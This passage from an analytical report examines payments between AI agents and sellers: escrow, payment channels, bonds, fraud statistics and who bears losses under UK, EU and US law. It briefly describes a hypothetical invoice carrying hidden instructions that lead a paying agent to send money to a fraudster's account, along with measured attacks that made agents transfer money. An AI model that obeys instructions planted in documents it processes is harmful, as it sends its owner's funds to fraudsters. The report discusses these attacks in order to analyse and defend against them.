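4. The seller reveals *t*. The vault decrypts the result, passes it to the buyer and credits the seller.

If the vault stops responding at the last step, the seller can complete the signature and collect through the blockchain. The signature is then public, so the vault can compute *t* from it and still decrypt the result. The adaptor signature therefore makes payment depend on delivery. The TEE also makes payment depend on the service being run, since it produces the pre-signature only after running the request.

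Opening and closing a channel used 83,687 gas, which Li and colleagues price at $3.35 on Ethereum, compared with $95.02 for 100 separate x402 payments. The ratio of 28 to 1 holds at any gas price, but the dollar amounts assume a much more expensive network than x402 buyers normally use. At Coinbase's fee, 100 payments cost sellers at most ten cents. A channel uses about as much gas as three or four single payments, so it isn't worth opening for one lookup, but for an agent that buys 500 a day, the cost per lookup is close to zero.

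Li and colleagues measured A402's delay of about 350 milliseconds on a single large server, with a 200-millisecond pause in place of a real service and 10 milliseconds of simulated network delay on each link. The protocol clearly adds little work, but the test provides little evidence about running a large AI model inside a TEE.

A402 gives stronger protection against non-delivery than an evaluator who signs, though it leaves several problems open:

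- The limits of TEEs and of proofs of execution still apply, and someone has to approve the fingerprint of the seller's program.
- A seller that goes silent after the vault has signed gets no money, but the buyer may have to close the channel on the blockchain to free the deposit. At Li and colleagues' prices, that costs $4.59.
- The design assumes that messages arrive eventually, and it sets no overall deadline for a purchase.

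For the supplier file, A402 could guarantee payment for running the agreed cleaning program, including a test for missing suppliers, but it can't evaluate the summary.

### Instalments and streaming payment

A buyer can reduce its risk without an evaluator by paying in parts. Suppose it pays for a job in ten instalments of 1 USDC, each in advance, and stops after the first failure. A seller that cares only about money will do the first nine parts, because each costs it 60 cents and earns it the next 1 USDC payment, and skip the tenth. The buyer loses 1 USDC instead of the 10 it could have lost by paying in full upfront.

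Paying in parts protects the buyer less if both sides know which part is last. In a ten-part job, the seller could keep the tenth prepayment without delivering and lose no later payments, so the buyer should refuse to prepay it. The ninth part then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. An open-ended contract or the hope of further business prevents this.

Each part also has to be useful on its own. If the buyer sends 4,000 records at a time, the seller can't find duplicates that are split across batches. The buyer would do better to put all records with similar tax numbers in the same batch, or to pay separately for the cleaned file and the summary.

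With streaming payment, the buyer pays continuously for a service such as rented computing. At $2 an hour, each second costs about 0.06 cents. If the two sides update a payment channel every second, a party that disappears can cheat the other of about that much. However, streaming doesn't verify the quality of the computing, and it needs a meter that the seller can't falsify.

### Paying unless someone objects

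Under ERC-8183, the buyer gets its money back if nobody acts. With a challenge period, the escrow instead pays the seller a set time after delivery unless the buyer objects. An honest seller no longer depends on a busy evaluator, but a buyer agent that is offline or doesn't check the file will pay even if the file is worthless. At 5 per cent annual interest, a three-day delay on a 10 USDC payment costs less than half a cent.

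The better default depends on who can cause the silence. If the buyer chose the evaluator, the escrow should pay the seller by default. If the seller could flood the buyer agent with deliveries, or deliver just before the period ends, the escrow should refund the buyer by default. In either case, someone has to resolve any objection.

Several proposals combine these elements. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), an operator watches for evidence from the seller's order or booking system, then either collects the escrowed money for the seller or cancels the charge. An optional arbiter can settle objections. The buyer has to trust the evidence from the seller's system, which may be reasonable for a hotel but not for an unknown data seller. *TessPay* (2026) releases escrowed money on proof that the task ran, such as a TEE attestation or a record of what a website sent. *VCAP* (2026), an IETF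 Internet-Draft from September, also ties release or refund to evidence that a program can check. All three still require someone to define evidence that matches what the buyer wanted.

### Deposits from sellers

Escrow alone only denies a cheat a payment it hadn't earned, so some systems add a bond, which puts the cheat's own money at risk. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* and tested 16 claims on Base. The firm that provides an agent promises that the agent will follow a rule, such as never paying more than a set amount. It also deposits a reserve and states how much it will pay out if the agent breaks the rule.

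While the agent works, software records its actions and, after each one, sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and posts its own bond, to discourage groundless complaints. The provider then has three days to hand over the full record. If it doesn't, or if the record doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins automatically. Otherwise, an independent verifier applies the rule to the record, and the contract pays out. The losing side bears the cost, so a user whose claim fails forfeits its bond to the provider.

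The system costs less than one cent per session to run. In three sets of test tasks, it caught 63.6 per cent of the runs in which an agent had broken a rule, and wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of the others. It caught more than 90 per cent of attacks that made an agent do something specific, such as transfer money, but less than 20 per cent of violations of customer-service rules, where the evidence was often buried in conversation. Recording customers' consent and similar facts in a fixed format raised the overall detection rate to 79.8 per cent.

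These rates measure broken rules, not missing deliveries. The system also assumes that the provider installs the recording software honestly, so it is better suited to a firm whose agent might misbehave than to a seller that sets out to steal. A dishonest provider can even recover its own deposit by posing as a customer, making its agent break the rule, and collecting the payout before the real victims file their claims. Hua and colleagues note that everyone can see an empty reserve, so the provider loses its reputation, but this is a weak deterrent where new identities are free. A bond locked for a single job and payable only to that job's buyer would prevent the trick.

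### When honesty pays

To work out how large the bond must be, suppose the seller won't meet this buyer again. The price is *p*, the bond is *d*, honest work costs the seller *c*, and cheating costs it nothing. The chance that someone detects a cheat in time is *q*, and a seller that is caught gets no payment and loses the bond.

An honest seller earns *p* − *c*. A cheat earns *p* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *d* with probability *q*, or (1 − *q*)*p* − *qd* on average. Honesty pays better when

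*p* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*p* − *qd*,

which simplifies to

*q*(*p* + *d*) > *c*.

For the data-cleaning job, *p* is 10 and *c* is 6. Without a bond, *q* must exceed 0.6, so the buyer has to catch more than three in five cheats. With a bond of 20 USDC, *q* only has to exceed 0.2.

The formula assumes that honest sellers always get paid. If a faulty check wrongly punishes them with probability *w*, they lose *w*(*p* + *d*) on average, and the condition for honesty becomes

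(*q* − *w*)(*p* + *d*) > *c*.

Honest sellers must also still make a profit, which requires *w*(*p* + *d*) < *p* − *c*. A bigger bond helps with the first condition and hurts with the second. Some bond can satisfy both only if

*w*/*q* < (*p* − *c*)/*p*.

The right-hand side is the seller's profit margin, which is 40 per cent here. With the rates Hua and colleagues measured, *w*/*q* is about 0.11, and any bond between roughly 0.50 and 50 USDC would work.

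AI judges do worse. For Qwen3.5 9B in Sun and colleagues' test of judges, *w* is 19/48 and *q* is 53/72, so *w*/*q* is 0.54. If those rates applied to this job, no bond would both deter cheats and leave honest sellers a profit. The same is true of the other three Qwen models. This comparison is harsh, because many of the answers in the test were borderline, and any judge should catch an empty file more often. But it suggests that a seller should lose its bond only for failures that a program can prove, such as missing records, and not for a summary a judge found weak.

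### When escrow costs more than it saves

Escrow is worth its cost to the buyer when

*f* × *q* × *p* > *k*,

where *f* is the share of sellers that would cheat without it and *k* is the cost of the escrow and the check. An ERC-8183 job needs about five blockchain transactions. If each costs as much as posting a review on Base, 0.27 cents, the total is about 1.4 cents.

That already exceeds the price of a weather lookup, so escrow for a single lookup would lose money even if every seller cheated. Escrow also refunds only the price, so it wouldn't cover the losses of a firm that sends out its vans because of a false forecast.

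For the 10 USDC job, if a program can catch every cheat at almost no cost, escrow is worth using when more than about one seller in 700 would cheat. With an AI evaluator that costs 20 cents and catches 74 per cent of cheats, the threshold is about 3 per cent of sellers. With a person who charges $4, it is 40 per cent. The value of *f* should be the cheating rate in a market without escrow, because a good escrow will drive away many cheats.

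| Value of the purchase | A program can check the work | The work needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
| A few cents, bought once | Pay directly under a spending cap | Pay directly, and drop the seller if the answer looks poor |
| A few cents, bought often | Pay directly with random checks, or use a channel like A402's if the seller has a TEE | Buy in small batches and read a sample |
| Computing rented by time | Streaming payment with an independent meter | Streaming payment, stopped when the output looks poor |
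| About $1 to $100 | Escrow with a check that the seller can start | Separate payments for the checkable part and the rest, with an AI evaluator that both sides accept |
| Several hundred dollars or more | The same escrow, plus a seller's bond for that job alone | Instalments, a human evaluator and a right of appeal |

The boundaries are approximate and change with network fees. If the 10 USDC job were split into 8 USDC for the cleaned file and 2 USDC for the summary, a wrong verdict on the summary would cost either side at most 2 USDC.

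## How much harm has been recorded, and who bears the loss?

Whether escrow is worth its cost depends on how often sellers cheat. Payment records don't show this, because a purchase that ended in fraud looks the same on the blockchain as an honest one. They can show roughly how much money is at risk, which is far less than the headline totals suggest.

### How much of the money comes from agents

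Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. They were worth about $52.7 million, or 26 cents each on average. The analysis comes from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. x402 doesn't require the buyer to be an AI agent, and an ordinary scheduled script leaves the same record.

Hodge first removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This left $25.62 million. Two tests then gave a range for the agents' share:

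- The loose test counted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. These payers accounted for 7.5 per cent of the remaining money, or about $1.9 million.
- The strict test also required the payer to have kept this up for months, and either to appear in an ERC-8004 registry or to have paid more than one seller. Only 0.6 per cent passed, or about $150,000.

Hodge estimates agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The tests for distinguishing agents from scripts assume that an agent buys different things at different prices, so an agent that bought the same one-cent weather reading 500 times a day would count as a script. Hodge acknowledges that the estimate may therefore be too low.

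### Payments that go round in circles

Much of the remaining traffic is not trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced where each payer's money came from and where each recipient sent it next. They then grouped addresses that shared a funder or had suspiciously similar names, and checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group.

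| Type of payment | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an address paid itself, or no money left the group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to one linked group | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: no link found between payer and recipient | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the self-payments came from three wallets in November 2025. They paid themselves 27.1 million times, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. In the busiest internal group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98 per cent of the money to the group's funder.

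Internal payments may be honest. A platform that funds its customers' wallets can produce the same pattern, so Ling and colleagues call only the first type manufactured. The unattributed payments are uncertain too, because the two sides may be connected even though no link was found. Only $187,861 of the unattributed money can be shown to have reached a service in the Bazaar's catalogue. Genuine trade on Base therefore lies between that figure and $20.3 million, the value of all payments not shown to be fictitious.

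Faking this activity costs the operators very little because facilitators pay the network fees. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to $355,583, or about a quarter of a cent each. When a buyer agent sees a high call count beside a listing, those calls may come from one operator repeatedly paying itself.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals vary by tens of millions of dollars, partly because they cover different periods and blockchains. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a count by the trading firm Keyrock, and Roy, in *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, reports one by the analytics company Chainalysis.

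| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, same study | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million |
| Chainalysis | Base, first nine months | Over 100 million | Not given |

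Differences in coverage can't fully explain why the totals differ. Ling and colleagues' two figures add up to $53.2 million, slightly more than Hodge's total, although they cover fewer blockchains and a shorter period. Keyrock counted more money in fewer payments.

The definition of an x402 payment matters more, because nothing on the blockchain labels one. Ling and colleagues counted USDC transfers of the type x402 uses, but only if one of 30 known facilitators had submitted them. Including transfers submitted by anyone else adds only 3 per cent to the number of payments but raises their total value to $772 million. Dune's *Agentic payments*, a dataset that other researchers draw on, also includes payments made through MPP.

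Counts of services vary for a similar reason. In May 2026, one index tracked 1,853 servers and another listed 767 services, according to Ling and colleagues' separate security analysis of x402. The Bazaar's June catalogue listed 25,163 resources that accepted payment on Base, but they used only 811 different payment addresses. Two websites that generate listings from templates had produced 77 per cent of the entries and earned about $2,234 between them. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Only 52 per cent of the web hosts still responded with a request for payment.

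In the April snapshot by Li and colleagues, one of the 420 domains held 77.5 per cent of the listings, and the top nine together held 87.8 per cent. A buyer agent therefore has far fewer sellers to choose from than the size of the catalogue suggests.

### Confirmed cases, demonstrations and warnings

Most published attacks on buyer agents are experiments, and many use invented shops or tokens with no value. They show that a theft is possible, but they are not records of thefts. Three findings from real services come closer:

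- Some shadow APIs seemed to sell answers from the wrong model, but the buyers were researchers testing them.
- ChatGPT recommended fraudulent shops. The shoe brand Russell & Bromley lost its own website after a takeover in January 2026, and fraudsters set up copies. In June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found some of them in ChatGPT's answers to shoppers, as RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* recounts. (RUSI, the Royal United Services Institute, is a British security think tank.)
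- Incident reports from live x402 services confirmed that one payment can obtain several deliveries, according to Ling and colleagues. In those cases the seller loses.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft from an agent that chose and paid a seller on its own. The Russell & Bromley case is the most relevant because it shows dishonest sellers getting into an assistant's recommendations outside a laboratory. But a person still had to decide to pay, and RUSI gives no figure for losses.

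Warnings are easier to find than records of harm. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned in October 2026 about "rogue agents". Britain's fraud-reporting service recorded a 370 per cent increase in reports that identified AI as enabling the fraud. That figure covers AI-enabled fraud in general, so it is weak evidence about agents that pay dishonest sellers.

Hodge's estimate puts a rough limit on direct losses. If agents spend $11,000 a month through x402 and sellers cheat them out of a tenth of it, they lose $1,100 a month. That figure excludes card purchases, losses from acting on false data, and money that a manipulated agent sends from its wallet by ordinary transfer.

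### What a lack of reports shows

Few reported thefts would be weak evidence that buyer agents are safe. The expected number of reports is

*N* × *f* × *d* × *r*,

where *N* is the number of purchases, *f* is the share in which the seller cheats, *d* is the share of those cheats that the buyer notices, and *r* is the share of noticed cheats that someone reports. Suppose agents make 100,000 one-cent purchases and sellers cheat on 5 per cent of them. If buyers notice one cheat in 50 and report one in 100 of those, 5,000 false deliveries lead to a single report. The total loss is $50.

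Both *d* and *r* are probably low in this market, because invented data is hard to spot and a one-cent loss is hardly worth reporting. Card disputes leave a record at the bank, but stablecoin payments have no equivalent. Hodge adds that agent payments are too small to trigger most banks' and regulators' value thresholds and too numerous for controls designed around human spending. Claims about who owns an agent are also voluntary and unverified, so an investigator may struggle to identify the victim.

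Large thefts are harder to overlook than small ones. According to Chainalysis, payments above $1 make up 95 per cent of the value that moves through x402, so most of the money is in payments large enough that an owner might notice the loss. But there is little to steal at present, so a low number of thefts today wouldn't show what would happen if agents routinely paid for jobs worth thousands of dollars.

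### Bank transfers in the UK and Europe

The law on payments mostly assumes that a person decides to pay. Arzu Abbasova's RUSI commentary of 2 December 2026 uses a hypothetical case to show why this is a problem. A small business has an agent that pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them.

The owner could try two ways of getting the money back. The first is to claim a refund under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which require a bank to promptly refund a payment the customer didn't authorise. A customer can consent in advance, without approving each payment, so the bank can argue that the owner authorised this one by giving the agent the job. The owner can reply that permission to pay invoices doesn't cover following a fraudster's instructions. The regulations don't settle which argument is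 right.

A narrow permission would strengthen the owner's case. If the agent were authorized to pay only existing suppliers, using verified bank details, a payment to a new account would clearly fall outside its authority. Buyer agents in an open market have much wider authority because they may choose their own sellers.

The other way is the UK's reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024 the scheme has covered consumers, charities and very small businesses. It applies only if the fraudster manipulated, deceived or persuaded "a consumer", and the rules don't specify whether deceiving the consumer's software counts. A delivery company with a fleet of vans may be too large to qualify. The scheme also doesn't cover work that is merely poor, because that isn't fraud.

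The 2017 regulations put the EU's second Payment Services Directive into UK law, so the question of what an agent's owner has consented to also arises in the EU.

### Cards and US law

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic payments. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that this limit may not apply to payments made by agents. A consumer who gives another person a card or login may be liable for payments they didn't intend that person to make. By the same reasoning, a consumer who gives card details to an agent may have to pay for its mistakes.

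This is the view of a lobby group whose members would otherwise bear the loss. The exception concerns "another person", and a court might decide that software isn't a person. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Bill Foster, a member of Congress, who doubted in June that the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent.

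Card companies can promise more than the law requires. American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* reports that American Express says it will cover errors involving the AI agent in purchases made with its agent tools. It is less clear whether an "error" includes a choice that a dishonest seller manipulated.

Elsewhere the merchant may end up paying. IXOPAY's *What the payments industry is telling us about trust in agentic commerce* argues that merchants bear the risk by default, because card issuers won't share it unless a transaction includes proof of what the customer wanted. IXOPAY sells payment software to merchants, so it has a commercial interest in the issue. But the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, which asked merchants who would be liable for a disputed £2,000 purchase by an agent, also calls the question unresolved.

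### Stablecoin payments

A buyer who pays in stablecoins bears the loss first, because the payment is final. The buyer may still have a legal claim against a seller that took the money and delivered nothing. Pursuing it requires identifying whoever controls a blockchain address, who may be in another country, and spending far more on lawyers than most of these purchases cost.

This may change in the UK, where the Treasury has consulted on new payment rules that would take account of stablecoins and AI agents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

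### Proving what the agent was allowed to do

*Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), argues that existing law can already assign liability but that evidence of who gave the agent authority is missing. GLEIF oversees a system of identity codes for companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same gap, using the example of two companies whose agents settle a payment with each other. The agents' access keys show what each agent could technically do. The limits on each agent's authority are on paper, where neither agent can read them, so in a dispute neither company can easily show whether anyone authorised the payment.

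AP2's signed mandates would supply some of this evidence. In September, EMVCo (2026), which maintains technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework that is also meant to establish that a consumer delegated a purchase to an agent.

Evidence that an agent had authority to buy doesn't settle every case, because a manipulated purchase can still fall within its mandate. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, points out that fraud controls and legal certainty also rely on payment systems that give the same result for the same input, but AI agents often don't.

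### How banks have responded

On 22 September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, published principles for purchases by AI agents. NatWest (2026) says it worked on the principles too. The banks want each transaction to carry a record that an auditor can follow from the customer's instruction to the payment's outcome, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that the banks also warned about the safety of such purchases.

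An audit trail would help a bank decide who should bear a loss, but it wouldn't prevent the loss. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) notes that payment and financial technology companies are already moving ahead with the technology, so banks may have limited influence over it.

Royal Bank of Canada went further, telling customers on 27 October that it would block third-party personal AI agents from its online banking because of concerns about fraud and consumer harm, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). The block stops a manipulated agent from moving money through a customer's online account. It doesn't affect an agent with its own stablecoin wallet, and could push some customers towards such wallets, where they have less protection.

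### Who should bear the loss?

Liability changes behaviour only if the party that pays can do something about the fraud. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and would prevent a fraction *r* of total losses *H*. A party that bears a share *s* of those losses has a financial reason to take the precaution when

*s* × *r* × *H* > *c*.

If users lose $200,000 a year and a $50,000 improvement would halve that, the improvement saves $100,000 for a developer that bears the whole loss. A developer that bears a quarter of the loss saves only $25,000, so it has no financial reason to make the improvement. If the loss is spread over a million users at 20 cents each, no single user has a reason to act either.

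One argument for leaving losses with users is that they choose the agent and set its budget. Another is that users who always got refunds could become careless or make false claims. But users can't easily tell which models resist manipulation, and they may not notice when their agent makes a bad deal. It seems fairer to hold them responsible for the limits they set than for how the agent reasons within those limits.

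Agent developers can do more to prevent losses because they choose the model, test it against manipulation, and decide whether the wallet checks a payment against the offer. Making them liable would encourage those precautions, but would probably also make agents more expensive and less likely to buy from unknown sellers. It wouldn't help a user who runs free software with no company behind it. Liability could depend on the mandate, with the developer paying when the agent exceeds it.

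A registry could test services and remove the ones that fail. By the earlier estimate, testing every resource in the Bazaar once would cost around $10,000, about 5 per cent of the $187,861 that demonstrably reached catalogued services on Base. A liable registry would have good reason to delete thousands of unused template listings. It would also have reason to reject honest newcomers, because it would share the cost of their failures but gain little from their success. A registry liable only for ignoring complaints or failed tests would have less reason to reject newcomers than one liable for every bad sale.

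Facilitators are attractive to regulators because there are few of them. The largest handles 64 per cent of x402 payments on Base, so a rule that bound it would reach most of those payments. But a facilitator doesn't see whether the service was any good, and its fees leave little room for refunds. Coinbase's fee of $0.001 would cover refunds if up to one in ten one-cent purchases were fraudulent, but only up to one in 10,000 jobs priced at 10 USDC. If facilitators were liable for refunds, they would have to charge a percentage of each payment, as card companies do, and check who their sellers are. Some sellers would then look for a facilitator in a country without the rule.

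The strongest case is for making dishonest sellers pay, since they cause the loss and keep the money. Liability deters them only if someone can identify them and collect. An established, registered company has something to lose, but a seller with a new address and no deposit can ignore a judgment. Unknown sellers therefore have to post a bond before the sale for liability to deter them.
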